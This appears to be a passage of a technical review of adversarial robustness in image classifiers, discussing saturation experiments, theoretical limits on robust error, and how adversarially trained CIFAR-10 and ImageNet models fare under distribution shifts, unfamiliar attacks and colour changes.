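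The proof uses the following inequality, where A is a region with a probability of at least ½, A_ε is everything within a distance ε of it, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution:

$$P(A_\epsilon)\ \ge\ \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(P(A))+\epsilon\sqrt{2\pi}\big)$$

For any one of the ten classes, let A be the other nine, which have a combined probability of 0.9. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, and ε√(2π) adds 1.25 when ε is 0.5. Since Φ(2.53) is 0.9944, at most 0.56% of all pictures belong to the chosen class and lie more than 0.5 from every other class. Across all ten classes, at most 5.6% of pictures are safe from a change of 0.5. Two random pictures in a cube of CIFAR-10's dimensions are typically 22.6 apart, so an attacker who moves a picture by 0.5 covers only about 2% of that distance.

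Ding and colleagues also calculate that, for random points in a ball of radius 1, a budget of 0.09 is enough to defeat at least 97%. They suggest this may partly explain why CIFAR-10 is less robust than MNIST, since CIFAR-10 pictures are "closer" to filling a ball than a cube. The comparison is weak because the ball is much smaller. Two random points in it are about 1.4 apart, so 0.09 is a larger share of the typical distance in the ball than 0.5 is in the cube.

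These results do not apply to real pictures because real pictures are nothing like random noise. The certified network for binarised MNIST has a robust error of at most 3% against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, which include every change with an ℓ2 length of 0.3. By contrast, the inequality implies that at least 79% of random pictures in ten equal classes are vulnerable to changes of that length.

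In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) prove that a classifier can be robust only if most pictures of at least one class are concentrated in a small region. They scale pictures with n pixel values to fit inside a ball of radius 1. If a classifier has a robust error of at most δ under ℓ2 changes of size ε, then at least one class must have at least 1 − δ of its pictures in a region with a volume of at most C·e^(−nε), where C is the volume of the region that the classifier assigns to that class.

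Robustness can change because a safe image has to lie at least ε inside the region for its class, and in high dimensions nearly all of a region's volume is close to its surface. For example, shrinking the radius of a 3,072-dimensional ball by 1% divides its volume by about 26 trillion.

Pal and colleagues call data of this kind "concentrated", and concentration in this sense helps robustness. The term is confusing because *It Is All About Data*, a survey, uses "high concentration" to mean nearly the opposite, that errors spread quickly as a region expands, which makes robustness poor.

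A small volume is necessary but not sufficient, since all the classes might occupy the same small region. Pal and colleagues prove that a robust classifier exists if, except for a small share of images, the classes occupy regions more than 2ε apart. The proof doesn't give a method for training one. It also reveals little about saturation or smoothing in particular, because the condition depends mainly on the distance between classes, which Ding and colleagues had already examined on their altered datasets.

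### Room to move and distance between classes

Saturation pushes pixel values towards 0 and 1, which has two geometric effects that could plausibly make a classifier more robust. One is that the attacker has less room to change the image. A pixel value in the middle of the scale can move up or down by ε, but a black pixel can only go up. Each image has 3,072 pixel values, so these restrictions multiply. Ding and colleagues calculated the volume of allowed changes around each test image and found that its geometric mean was smaller at saturation level ∞ than for the original CIFAR-10 by a factor of 2^2988.

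To test whether the lack of room to change pixel values had protected the saturated pictures, they let the attack push values below 0 and above 1. If it had, robust accuracy should have fallen sharply. Instead, it went from 79.7% to 79.4% at level ∞, stayed at 79.4% at level 16, and went from 43.2% to 43.0% on the original pictures. The largest drop was on binarised MNIST, from 98.1% to 96.1%.

The volumes also count against this explanation. Between the original pictures and level 16, the attacker lost only 303 bits of room, but robust accuracy rose by 36 points. From level 16 to level ∞, the attacker lost another 2,685 bits, and robust accuracy rose by 0.3 points.

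Saturation also moves the classes further apart. To measure this, Ding and colleagues calculated each picture's average ℓ2 distance to the nearest 10% of pictures in other classes. They then averaged the smallest 10% of these distances in each class. They did not use ℓ∞ distance because almost any two pictures differ by nearly the whole scale in at least one pixel. Across the altered datasets, robust accuracy generally rose with the distance between classes.

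They then broke the connection. By reducing the contrast of the original and binarised digits, they brought the classes as close together as in three of the smoothed versions, and retrained. These are the robust accuracies, in per cent:

| Distance between classes | Smoothed digits | Original digits, lower contrast | Binarised digits, lower contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.12 | 91.3 | 94.6 | 98.6 |
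| 7.01 | 90.3 | 95.5 | 98.6 |
| 6.85 | 89.6 | 94.9 | 98.5 |

Robust accuracy differs by seven to nine points even when the distance between classes is the same, so that distance alone cannot explain the results. The pixel values seem to explain more. In the palest binarised version, black pixels have a value of about 0.1 and white pixels about 0.9. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.3 can bring them to about 0.4 and 0.6, but rounding would still recover the original digit. Smoothed digits have grey pixels that the attacker can push to either side of 0.5. Two datasets can therefore have the same distance between classes even if one has many more pixel differences small enough for the attacker to erase.

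The survey *It Is All About Data* notes that researchers have no standard way to measure class separation, and that most study one property of the data at a time even though changing one usually changes others. Ding's contrast test is valuable because it held one property fixed.

### How robust could any classifier be?

The distance between classes limits how well any classifier can perform under attack, and *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) shows how to calculate this limit. If two pictures from different classes differ by no more than twice the attacker's budget, the attacker can turn both into the same picture, halfway between them, so any classifier must get at least one of them wrong. The smallest possible number of errors is therefore the largest number of such pairs that can be formed without using any picture twice.

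For example, if there are 2,000 pictures in each of two classes and 500 such pairs, every classifier will make at least 500 errors in 4,000, a robust error of 12.5%. In general,

$$\text{lowest robust error}=\tfrac{1}{2}(1-C)$$

where C is the share of each class left without a partner, here 0.75. (C is an optimal transport cost, the least effort needed to turn one distribution into another.) Bhagoji and colleagues prove that some classifier reaches this limit exactly.

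For two of CIFAR-10's classes, with 2,000 training pictures from each, the method gave a lowest possible robust error of zero for ℓ∞ budgets up to about 0.2, more than six times the usual 8/255. The positions of the pictures in these two classes therefore do not force a classifier to make errors at 8/255, and saturation cannot lower the limit further.

Their ℓ2 results are the opposite of what we would expect if the distance between classes explained the difference in robustness. Reducing the best possible classifier to guessing took a much larger perturbation budget on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, so the CIFAR-10 classes were further apart, yet trained networks are far less robust on CIFAR-10.

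*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) reports similar separation in MNIST, CIFAR-10, the house-number dataset SVHN and a subset of ImageNet. Apart from a handful of very noisy examples, the closest pictures from different classes were separated by three to seven times the usual attack radius. A robust classifier for those pictures must therefore exist.

Trained networks fall far short of the lowest possible loss. In *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (2021), that loss was zero on CIFAR-10 at ℓ2 budgets of 1.0 and 2.0, but adversarially trained networks reached a robust accuracy of just above 50% at 1.0 and below 50% at 2.0. These calculations compared two classes at a time.

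*Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) extended limits on accuracy under attack to many classes, where three or more pictures can conflict at once. Suppose three equally common pictures come from three different classes. If the attacker can make any two identical but not all three, a classifier that guesses between the two candidates is right half the time. If the attacker can make all three identical, a classifier that guesses among them is right a third of the time. Dai and colleagues found that the gap between adversarially trained classifiers and the best possible classifier was much larger with many classes than with two.

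A limit of zero applies only to a fixed collection of pictures. A program could reach it by memorising every picture and its nearby variations, and still be unable to classify new pictures. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) describes one way this can happen. A picture may be a safe distance from every other class, yet closer to one of them than to any other picture in its own class. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest known picture would then mislabel it even without an attack. Separation therefore makes robustness possible for the pictures in the collection, but it does not ensure that a classifier will learn a rule that also works on new ones.

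### Many weak clues

Bhagoji and colleagues also analysed an idealised dataset that comes closer to explaining the effect of saturation. Two classes are equally common, and each feature of a picture follows a normal distribution, with a mean of +μ in one class and −μ in the other. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of β can move every feature by β towards the other class. This completely erases any feature with μ below β, and leaves μ − β of the others. If the features are independent, the lowest robust error is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies above α, where

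$$\alpha^{2}=\sum_i\left(\frac{\mu_i-\min(\mu_i,\beta)}{\sigma_i}\right)^{2}$$

and σᵢ is the standard deviation of feature i.

In an invented example, pictures have one strong feature with μ = 0.2 and 1,000 weak ones with μ = 0.02, all with a standard deviation of 0.2. Without an attack, the weak features together are very useful, and the best classifier has an error of 0.05%. An attack with a budget of 0.03 erases all the weak features, and the lowest robust error is 20%.

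Stretching each weak feature by a factor of three raises μ to 0.06 and the standard deviation to 0.6. This change is reversible, so the lowest clean error is still 0.05%. But a budget of 0.03 now removes only half of μ, and the lowest robust error falls to 3.6%.

Saturation similarly stretches small differences between the many CIFAR-10 pixels near mid-grey beyond the attacker's reach. Smoothing creates intermediate greys that are easier to overturn. Of the geometric explanations, this one best fits the retraining results, including the contrast test in which equal distances gave unequal robustness.

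However, the Gaussian model cannot fully explain the change, because even its best classifier fails on some attacked pictures, while for real photographs the lowest achievable error under attack at 8/255 appears to be zero. The model is informative about real networks only if they depend on many weak clues that a better classifier would not need.

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, used a related Gaussian model to study which features a classifier relies on after training on attacked data. In their experiments, ℓ∞ attacks could shift this reliance towards features that truly determine the label, especially when those features separated the classes clearly. They measured separation as the distance between class centres relative to the spread around them. Stretching a feature changes both in proportion, so this measure alone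 would not reflect the change in the example above. Their experiments used only synthetic data, so they apply to Ding's photographs indirectly at most.

### The same distances, but less robustness

If robust accuracy depended only on distances, a change that preserved them all should not affect it. An experiment by Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, lets us check this. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from coarse ones that span the whole image to fine ones that alternate from pixel to pixel. The researchers measured how much of each pattern an image contained, reversed the order so that the amounts of coarse and fine patterns swapped, and built a new image from the result.

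This "flip" is reversible and leaves the ℓ2 distance between any two pictures unchanged. The researchers also converted the attacker's constraints, so that every allowed attack on a flipped picture corresponded to an allowed attack of the same size on the original. The best possible classifier is therefore exactly as robust on one version as on the other. The trained networks were not, as these accuracies show, in per cent:

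| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy, ordinary training, original | The same, flipped | Robust accuracy, adversarial training, original | The same, flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | 89.39 | 87.42 | 50.15 | 35.64 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 90.05 | 88.67 | 52.38 | 37.24 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | 93.03 | 91.19 | 54.86 | 42.32 |
| MNIST, LeNet | 99.35 | 99.34 | 76.01 | 74.68 |
| MNIST, ResNet-18 | 99.53 | 99.52 | 80.26 | 81.97 |

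On CIFAR-10, flipping the pictures lowers the clean accuracy of ordinary networks by at most two points, but it lowers the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks by 13 to 15 points. On MNIST, the flip makes little difference. Since the flip gives the attacker no advantage, the drop in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 must come from what the networks learned. One plausible reason is that convolutional networks, which combine neighbouring pixels, suit photographs in which neighbouring pixels resemble each other.

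Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues did not tune the training for flipped pictures, and they warn that better results may be possible. They also did not ask people to label the flipped pictures, so the flip may not count as a meaning-preserving change. This matters little for the question of cause, because the experiment still shows that adversarial training can be far more sensitive than ordinary training to how pictures encode the same information, even when the distances between pictures stay the same.

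Their explanation is that a network places its decision boundaries only along directions that help it tell the training classes apart. In a test with 100-dimensional synthetic data, only one direction distinguished the two classes. The median distance to the boundary was 2.5 along that direction and 102 within a small set of random directions at right angles to it. A network trained on CIFAR-10 images with the fine patterns removed became almost insensitive to such patterns.

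Adversarial training had a similar effect, though less directly. The attacks during training on CIFAR-10 consisted almost entirely of coarse patterns, but the distance to the decision boundary grew most along fine ones. So a small change to the training images can make a network stop using features that the change barely affected.

Saturation and smoothing could well have such effects, since both alter the mix of coarse and fine patterns. But nobody has made these measurements on Ding's datasets, and the idea doesn't predict whether robustness will rise or fall. Smoothing removed fine detail from the digits, and robust accuracy on them fell.

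### Larger networks and more pictures

If learning is the bottleneck, a larger network or more training data should help. Ding and colleagues give a geometric reason to expect that robustness needs a larger network. Suppose one class lies on a small sphere, the other lies on a larger sphere around it, and a boundary made of flat faces separates them. In 3,072 dimensions, the theorem they cite requires at least 47 faces if the outer radius is 20 times the inner one, and at least 4.7 million if it is ten times. Adversarial training in effect moves the classes closer together, because the network has to separate everything the attacker can reach. A network with plenty of capacity for the clean pictures may therefore have too little for the attacked ones.

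In the experiments, widening the networks raised test robust accuracy at first, but the gains mostly stopped at the standard width on MNIST and at a quarter of the standard width on CIFAR-10.

Training on more images narrowed the gap between training and test robustness. Ding and colleagues trained on 1,000, 3,000, 9,000 and 27,000 images, and on the full training set. On MNIST the gains levelled off by 27,000 images, but on CIFAR-10 test robust accuracy was still rising with the full set. This suggests that a shortage of data limits robustness on CIFAR-10, which would explain why the widest network overfitted the original images so badly.

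Theory suggests that the amount of data needed to learn a robust classifier may depend on the pixel values. According to *It Is All About Data*, more examples are needed when the data follow a mixture of Gaussian distributions than when every feature has only two possible values. In one Gaussian model that Bhagoji and colleagues discuss, the number of examples needed grows roughly with the number of dimensions times the square of the attacker's budget. If that held for photographs, halving the attacker's effective budget would cut the number of examples needed to a quarter. This would fit the milder overfitting on saturated pictures, whose values are close to 0 and 1.

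But Ding and colleagues found that binarised MNIST and CIFAR-10 at level ∞ needed different amounts of data, even though both consist entirely of zeros and ones.

The quality of the training images matters as well as their number. Zimmerli and colleagues compared models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images and found that robustness grew only logarithmically with the amount of data, so each further gain took many times more images. Careful selection of the data made more difference than volume.

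Choosing suitable data may still not be enough to make a network robust. Many researchers attribute adversarial examples to "non-robust features", patterns that help predict the label but that an attacker can reverse with a small change. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) finds evidence of a second source of vulnerability, which it calls adversarial bugs. It also examines networks given ordinary training on a "robust dataset", whose images are designed to contain only features that survive attack. Attackers could manipulate the features of a ResNet-50 trained on a robust version of CIFAR-10 about as strongly as those of a network trained on the usual images. The network still seems to rely on non-robust features, which suggests that a dataset's contents do not fully determine what a network learns from it.

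A fairly simple experiment could show how much of Ding's result comes from the attacker's budget and how much from learning. Researchers would retrain on saturated photographs but convert the budget, as Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues did, so that the attacker could make only changes that correspond to 8/255 on the original photographs. If robust accuracy fell from 79% back to about 43%, the fixed budget would explain most of the gain. If it stayed high, that would mean saturated photographs are easier to learn robustly.

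## Does a finished robust model stay robust when its images shift?

Fixed-model tests measure how a network performs when fog or a new camera changes its images and it isn't retrained. An adversarially trained network usually stays far more robust than an ordinary one, but it loses a large part of the robust accuracy it had on its original kind of image.

### 706 models and 23 shifts

In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested 706 models, nearly all of them adversarially trained. They took 187 from published work and trained the rest themselves. Most were trained on CIFAR-10, 396 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and 239 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Another 56 were trained on ImageNet with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

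The benchmark has 23 "dataset shifts". Fifteen are corruptions applied by software to the usual test images at five levels of severity. They include three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, fog, snow, frost, JPEG compression, and changes in brightness and contrast. The other eight are separate collections of images, four for each of the two datasets. Some contain new photographs of the same classes, and others contain artworks of them. The benchmark tests each model on all 15 corruptions and the four collections for its dataset.

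The researchers attacked each shifted image with the same budget that the model had trained against, measured from the shifted image. AutoAttack would have been too slow for 80 rounds of testing per model, so they used MM5, an attack that runs about 32 times faster. When they ran both attacks on shifted images for ten of the models, MM5 gave robust accuracies at most 0.4 points higher than AutoAttack did.

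To get one score per model, they averaged the 75 corruption results, averaged the four results on separate collections, and took the mean of the two:

$$R_{\text{shift}}=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{75}\sum_{i=1}^{15}\sum_{j=1}^{5}R_{i,j}+\frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4}R_{k}\right)$$

Here R_{i,j} is the robust accuracy under corruption i at severity j, and R_k is the robust accuracy on collection k. Each collection makes up an eighth of the score and fog makes up a thirtieth, so a model can do badly in fog with little effect on its overall score.

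The table shows the robust accuracy of each group's most robust model (in per cent) and the group's average loss of robust accuracy (in percentage points).

| Group | Clean accuracy, original | Clean accuracy, shifted | Robust accuracy, original | Robust accuracy, shifted | Average loss of robust accuracy in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 93.2 | 76.0 | 70.7 | 44.4 | 18 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 95.5 | 80.0 | 85.0 | 60.8 | 20 |
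| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 78.9 | 45.8 | 59.8 | 23.6 | 27 |

The best ℓ∞ model on CIFAR-10 loses 26.3 points of robust accuracy when its images shift, falling from 70.7% to 44.4%. Part of this loss occurs because the model makes more mistakes on shifted images even without an attack, with accuracy falling from 93.2% to 76.0%. The rest occurs because attacks succeed more often on shifted images, where only 58% of the model's correct answers survive, compared with 76% on the original images. If that share had stayed at 76%, robust accuracy on the shifted images would have been about 57.7%, so each cause accounts for roughly half of the loss.

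### Fog and contrast cost more than noise

Many of the 23 shifts change more than a picture's appearance. Heavy blur destroys detail, and the makers of one ImageNet collection chose its photographs because ordinary networks misclassified them. Fog and contrast come closer to preserving meaning, and they are among the most damaging shifts. The CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models lose an average of 32 points of robust accuracy under the contrast corruption and 30 under fog. They lose 12 under impulse noise (which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values), 9 under Gaussian noise, and 8 under shot noise (the grain in photographs taken in poor light).

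Thick fog could hide the labeled object in a picture only 32 pixels wide, so some of the 30 points may reflect lost information.

The attacker's fixed budget may explain part of the difference. The contrast corruption lowers an image's contrast, and fog does too by adding a bright haze, but the budget stays at 8/255. If contrast falls by half, 8/255 does what 16/255 would have done on the original image. This favours the attacker, as it did with the greyer photographs in the retraining experiments. Noise doesn't reduce contrast like this, so it doesn't give the attacker the same advantage.

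The benchmark keeps the attack budget fixed when contrast falls, so it can't show how much of the 32-point drop comes from the attack becoming stronger relative to the image. Researchers could test this by reducing the budget in proportion to the contrast. If that recovered most of the 32 points, the attack's greater relative strength would be the main problem. Otherwise, the network itself would be handling low-contrast images badly.

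Individual models can differ greatly from the average. A model trained with a method called HAT loses 46 points under Gaussian noise, five times the average loss. It ranks 22nd for robust accuracy on original pictures, but 57th when Li and colleagues combine its scores on shifted pictures with its scores against unfamiliar attacks.

### More robust models lose more points

For most dataset shifts, robust accuracy on the shifted images rises almost linearly with robust accuracy on the original images (R² is above 0.9, where 1 is a perfect linear fit). A model's robust accuracy on the original test images is therefore a good predictor of its robust accuracy on many kinds of shifted images.

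More robust models lose more points when images shift, because robust accuracy rises more slowly across models on shifted images than on the originals. In the published table of selected CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models, the most robust model falls from 70.7% to 44.4%, and the least robust from 43.3% to 25.3%. Between these two models, each extra point of robust accuracy on the original images corresponds to about 0.7 points on the shifted ones.

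Li and colleagues describe diminishing returns, reporting that the top model loses 30 points of robust accuracy and the bottom model loses 18. Those figures combine shifted images with unfamiliar attacks. On shifted images alone, the losses are 26.3 and 18.0 points, and the top model keeps a larger share of its original robust accuracy, 63% against 58%. The model with the higher original score was still the better choice in this case.

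Extending the line to a model with 100% robust accuracy on original pictures gives a rough ceiling for current methods. On shifted pictures, the predicted ceiling is 66% for the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ group, 71% for the ℓ2 group and 43% for ImageNet. A line through just the two models above gives about 65% for the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ group, close to the full group's 66%. The prediction for CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ extends nearly 30 points beyond the best model tested, and a new kind of training could break the pattern. A few existing methods already do better than the line predicts, mainly against unfamiliar attacks.

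The line fits less well for fog, contrast and noise, and the models that depart from it are mostly the better ones. The usual robustness score is therefore a less reliable guide for the two shifts that matter most here. On ImageNet under fog, the line is also nearly flat, so ten more points of robust accuracy on clear images correspond to about one more point in fog.

Clean accuracy cannot replace robust accuracy as a predictor of a model's robustness on shifted images. Among the CIFAR-10 models, Li and colleagues found no evident correlation between clean accuracy on original images and robust accuracy on shifted ones. CARD-Deck, a method designed to withstand corruptions but not attacks, reached 83.5% clean accuracy on shifted images but only 0.5% accuracy under attack.

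### Measurements from 2026

More recent networks still lose a lot of robust accuracy. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, adversarially trained networks that had already learned from ImageNet. They compared updating all of a network's parameters with updating only the 5% or so that responded most strongly to attacks. Their October 2026 results include tests on shifted pictures under a 20-step PGD attack, in per cent:

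| Test pictures | Clean accuracy, all parameters | Robust accuracy, all parameters | Clean accuracy, sparse | Robust accuracy, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CIFAR-10 | 85.0 | 43.6 | 82.6 | 44.4 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 72.8 | 25.1 | 70.0 | 28.2 |
| CINIC-10, ImageNet part | 60.6 | 22.5 | 59.1 | 24.3 |
| CIFAR-10 with the most severe corruptions | 69.6 | 25.2 | 68.3 | 27.9 |

The first row comes from ViT-B, a vision transformer. The table of shifted results doesn't list a network, so the comparison is valid only if those results also come from ViT-B. If they do, full training loses about 18 points of robust accuracy under corruption, the same as the average in OODRobustBench. The two figures are not quite equivalent, because the 2026 test uses only the highest severity and the 2023 average includes milder corruptions and other collections.

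CIFAR-10.1 contains 2,000 new photographs from the same source as CIFAR-10, in the same ten classes. Nobody recoloured or blurred them, yet the fully trained network lost 18 points of robust accuracy on them, as much as it did under the most severe corruptions. The score's margin of error is about two points, far too small to explain the drop. A fall in robust accuracy after someone installs a new camera therefore doesn't prove that the camera's colours are to blame, because the new pictures may be a little harder. The corruption tests avoid this problem because they alter the original test pictures.

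The fully trained network had the highest clean accuracy of the adversarially trained networks on every shifted set, but the sparse one had the highest robust accuracy. Their robust accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on the original CIFAR-10 and by about three on CIFAR-10.1. On Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class dataset of small photographs, the fully trained network's robust accuracy fell from 18.6% on the original images to 2.6% under the most severe corruptions, where the sparse network reached only 2.8%.

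### Attacks that the models had not trained against

Li and colleagues also kept the original pictures and changed the attack, which they call a "threat shift". They used six attacks on each model. Two limited the change by a norm, but with a larger budget than in training or a different norm. Of the other four, ReColor changes a picture's colours, StAdv warps it by moving its pixels slightly, and PPGD and LPA use a neural network's estimate of how different two pictures look to a person to limit the change.

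Average robust accuracy fell by 18 points in the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ group, 42 in the ℓ2 group and 22 in the ImageNet group, compared with accuracy under the attack used in training. The ℓ2 drop is probably so large partly because two of that group's tests were much stronger than its training attack. One doubled the ℓ2 budget to 1, and the other allowed ℓ∞ changes of 8/255, which can far exceed the usual ℓ2 budget.

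Robustness to one norm-limited attack predicts robustness to another fairly well, with R² above 0.7 in every group. It also predicts robustness to ReColor, but hardly predicts robustness to warping (StAdv) or to LPA. Among the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models, the R² between ordinary robust accuracy and robust accuracy against either of these two attacks is close to zero.

A plausible reason for the difference is that mild recolouring changes each pixel by a limited amount, much as an ℓ∞ attack does. Warping moves edges, so even a tiny movement can change some pixels completely. The correlation with ReColor means that models that score higher against pixel attacks also tend to score higher against this particular recolouring attack, at the one strength tested. It doesn't mean that the models resist recolouring well.

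### Training on several kinds of picture

In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) reached the seemingly opposite conclusion that robustness does carry over to unseen kinds of picture. They trained each network on several "domains" and tested it on one it had not seen. In the PACS dataset, for example, the domains are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. In TerraIncognita, a dataset of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, each location is a domain.

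The networks started from a ResNet-50 that had learned from ImageNet. Half of the training loss came from clean pictures and half from pictures under a PGD attack, with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. These are the results, averaged over four runs, with robust accuracy under AutoAttack, in per cent:

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, training domains | Clean accuracy, unseen domain | Robust accuracy, training domains | Robust accuracy, unseen domain |
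|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 92.8 | 75.3 | 76.0 | 56.7 |
| OfficeHome | 72.0 | 52.2 | 52.3 | 34.0 |
| VLCS | 79.7 | 69.2 | 58.8 | 47.1 |
| TerraIncognita | 71.6 | 27.5 | 52.9 | 4.0 |

On the first three datasets, robust accuracy falls by 12 to 19 points, close to the average loss of 18 points for Li's CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models. The two studies draw different conclusions from similar losses because they use different baselines. Alhamoud and colleagues compare an adversarially trained network with an ordinary one, whose robust accuracy on the unseen domain was below 0.4% on all four datasets, so 56.7% is a great success by comparison. Li and colleagues compare each network with its own score on familiar images, which makes a similar result a serious loss. Alhamoud's comparison is useful for deciding whether to train adversarially at all, and Li's for deciding how far to trust a published robustness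 score.

The designs differ in other ways too. A network trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons may learn to ignore differences in style, while the CIFAR-10 models learned from a single dataset. The attacker's budget was also only a quarter of the usual 8/255. The table alone doesn't show how much the variety helped. To find out, researchers would have to train some networks on one domain and others on several, with the same number of images and the same budget.

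On PACS, most of the loss would happen even without an attack. The share of correct answers that survive the attack falls only from 82% on the training domains to 75% on the unseen one. It falls by a similar amount on OfficeHome and VLCS, but on TerraIncognita it drops from 74% to 14%. Across the datasets, a standard measure of how much the unseen domain visually resembled the training domains was a poor predictor of how well robustness carried over.

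Compared with ordinary training, adversarial training also lowered clean accuracy on unseen domains in all four datasets, by about 5 points on PACS and 17 on TerraIncognita. A stronger training method, TRADES, raised robust accuracy on every unseen domain but lowered clean accuracy on three of the four.

### Saturated pictures without an attack

All the robust accuracies so far were measured with both a shift and an attack. Tests without an attack show whether adversarial training has made a network more or less sensitive to the shift itself.

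In *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang and Zhu (2019) trained networks on ordinary pictures and tested them on pictures altered with the saturation formula that Ding and colleagues used. Saturation level 2 is again the original picture, and lower levels are greyer.

For each network they counted only the pictures that it had classified correctly before the change, then measured how many it still got right. This stops a network from looking sensitive merely because it made more mistakes to begin with. They also included an "underfitted" network, an ordinary one with about the same clean accuracy as the most heavily defended network. The results for CIFAR-10, in per cent, include the network trained against ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255:

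| Saturation level | Ordinary | Ordinary, underfitted | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 56.0 | 50.3 | 47.0 |
| 1 | 91.0 | 87.7 | 81.0 |
| 4 | 93.1 | 89.9 | 89.2 |
| 8 | 70.0 | 66.1 | 75.5 |
| 16 | 48.3 | 43.4 | 69.1 |
| 1024 | 31.1 | 26.1 | 64.6 |

At high saturation, the adversarially trained network does much better than the others. Zhang and Zhu attribute this to its reliance on shape, because strong saturation removes texture but keeps outlines. It has no advantage at saturation level 4, so the benefit appears only when the change is severe.

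Ding and colleagues retrained ordinary networks on pictures saturated to level 16, and these networks did almost as well as on the originals. Zhang and Zhu's ordinary network, which had never seen saturated pictures, kept fewer than half of its correct answers at that level. The saturated pictures still contained enough information to identify the objects, but Zhang and Zhu's network hadn't learned to use it in that form.

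Zhang and Zhu report that reducing saturation harms all the networks to a similar degree, but in their tables the adversarially trained network seems to do slightly worse. At level 1 on CIFAR-10, it keeps 81% of its correct answers, compared with 91% for the ordinary network and 88% for the underfitted one. It also keeps the smallest share at that level on Tiny ImageNet and on Caltech-256, a collection of larger photographs, though by smaller margins. At level 0.25, where pictures are almost uniformly grey, all three CIFAR-10 networks keep between 21% and 28%.

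### Turning the colours round

Adversarial training fared worst in a test of hue changes. *The Shape of Events* (Kihara, Yasuki and Taki, September 2026) studies networks that learn from event cameras, which record changes in brightness. It compares nine versions of a ResNet-34 on ImageNet. The researchers rotated all the colours in the test images around the colour wheel in steps of 36 degrees and averaged accuracy over the ten positions, including the original.

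The table gives percentages for three of the nine versions. Half of the noise-trained network's training pictures contained random noise. The last column gives accuracy on test pictures with very fine-grained noise.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Average over ten hues | Greyscale | Very fine noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.9 | 61.8 | 62.4 | 44.3 |
| Adversarial | 66.0 | 50.6 | 49.5 | 64.5 |
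| With random noise | 74.4 | 62.6 | 63.3 | 58.2 |

The adversarially trained network is 11.2 points behind the ordinary one on the hue test, but it was already 7.9 points behind on unaltered images. Its accuracy falls by an average of about 17 points when the hue is rotated (excluding the original hue), the largest drop among the nine networks. The ordinary network's accuracy falls by about 13. Removing the colour lowers the adversarially trained network's accuracy by 16.5 points and the ordinary network's by 11.5.

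The comparison isn't entirely fair to adversarial training. The ordinary network trained for 120 passes through the data and the adversarially trained one for only 50. Kihara and colleagues also switched off some random image changes for the adversarially trained network, because they might have interfered with the attacks. Some of those changes affect colour, so training with them could account for part of the ordinary network's advantage. The attack budget during training was 8/255, twice the usual for ImageNet, and each network comes from a single run. The result is a good reason to suspect that adversarial training increases sensitivity to colour, but a test with matched training would be much stronger evidence.

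Another of their results conflicts with Zhang and Zhu's. When they turned each picture into pure black and white, using a threshold chosen for that picture, accuracy fell to 29.8% for the adversarially trained network and 41.4% for the ordinary one. The networks kept 45% and 56% of their clean accuracy, respectively. In Zhang and Zhu's experiment, the adversarially trained network did far better than the ordinary one when saturation pushed almost every value to 0 or 1.

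Colour may explain the difference. Some colour survives even at the highest saturation levels, whereas black-and-white pictures have none. A network that has learned to ignore fine texture but depends more on colour could therefore do well on saturated images and badly on black-and-white ones. The two studies also used different datasets and training, so this explanation is a guess.

### Coarse and fine patterns

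In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), Yin and colleagues proposed an explanation for why adversarial training helps with noise but not with fog, based on the coarse and fine wave patterns that make up a picture. Random noise changes every pixel independently, so much of it consists of fine patterns. Fog varies slowly across a picture, so it is mostly coarse. A loss of contrast is also mostly coarse, because the difference between a photograph and its paler copy is a faint version of the photograph, and photographs consist mainly of coarse patterns.

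Fine patterns are faint in natural photographs, so an attacker who can change each pixel only slightly can still overturn them easily. Adversarial training therefore teaches a network to rely on coarse patterns. This makes the network more accurate when noise spoils the fine patterns, but less accurate when fog or low contrast disturbs the coarse ones. Kihara and colleagues likewise summarise the 2019 findings as showing that training against attacks or with noise improves accuracy under noise and blur but markedly lowers it under fog.

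Zhang and Zhu tested which patterns networks rely on by removing some from Caltech-256 pictures. With only coarse patterns left, an adversarially trained network kept 71.1% of its correct answers and an ordinary one kept 15.8%. With only fine patterns left, the adversarially trained network kept 3.6% and the ordinary one 16.5%. This is strong evidence that the two networks use different patterns.

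The 2026 results support the part of the explanation about noise. Very fine noise lowers the ordinary network's accuracy by 29.6 points and the adversarially trained network's by only 1.5. But adversarial training does not make every model resistant to noise, since HAT loses 46 points.

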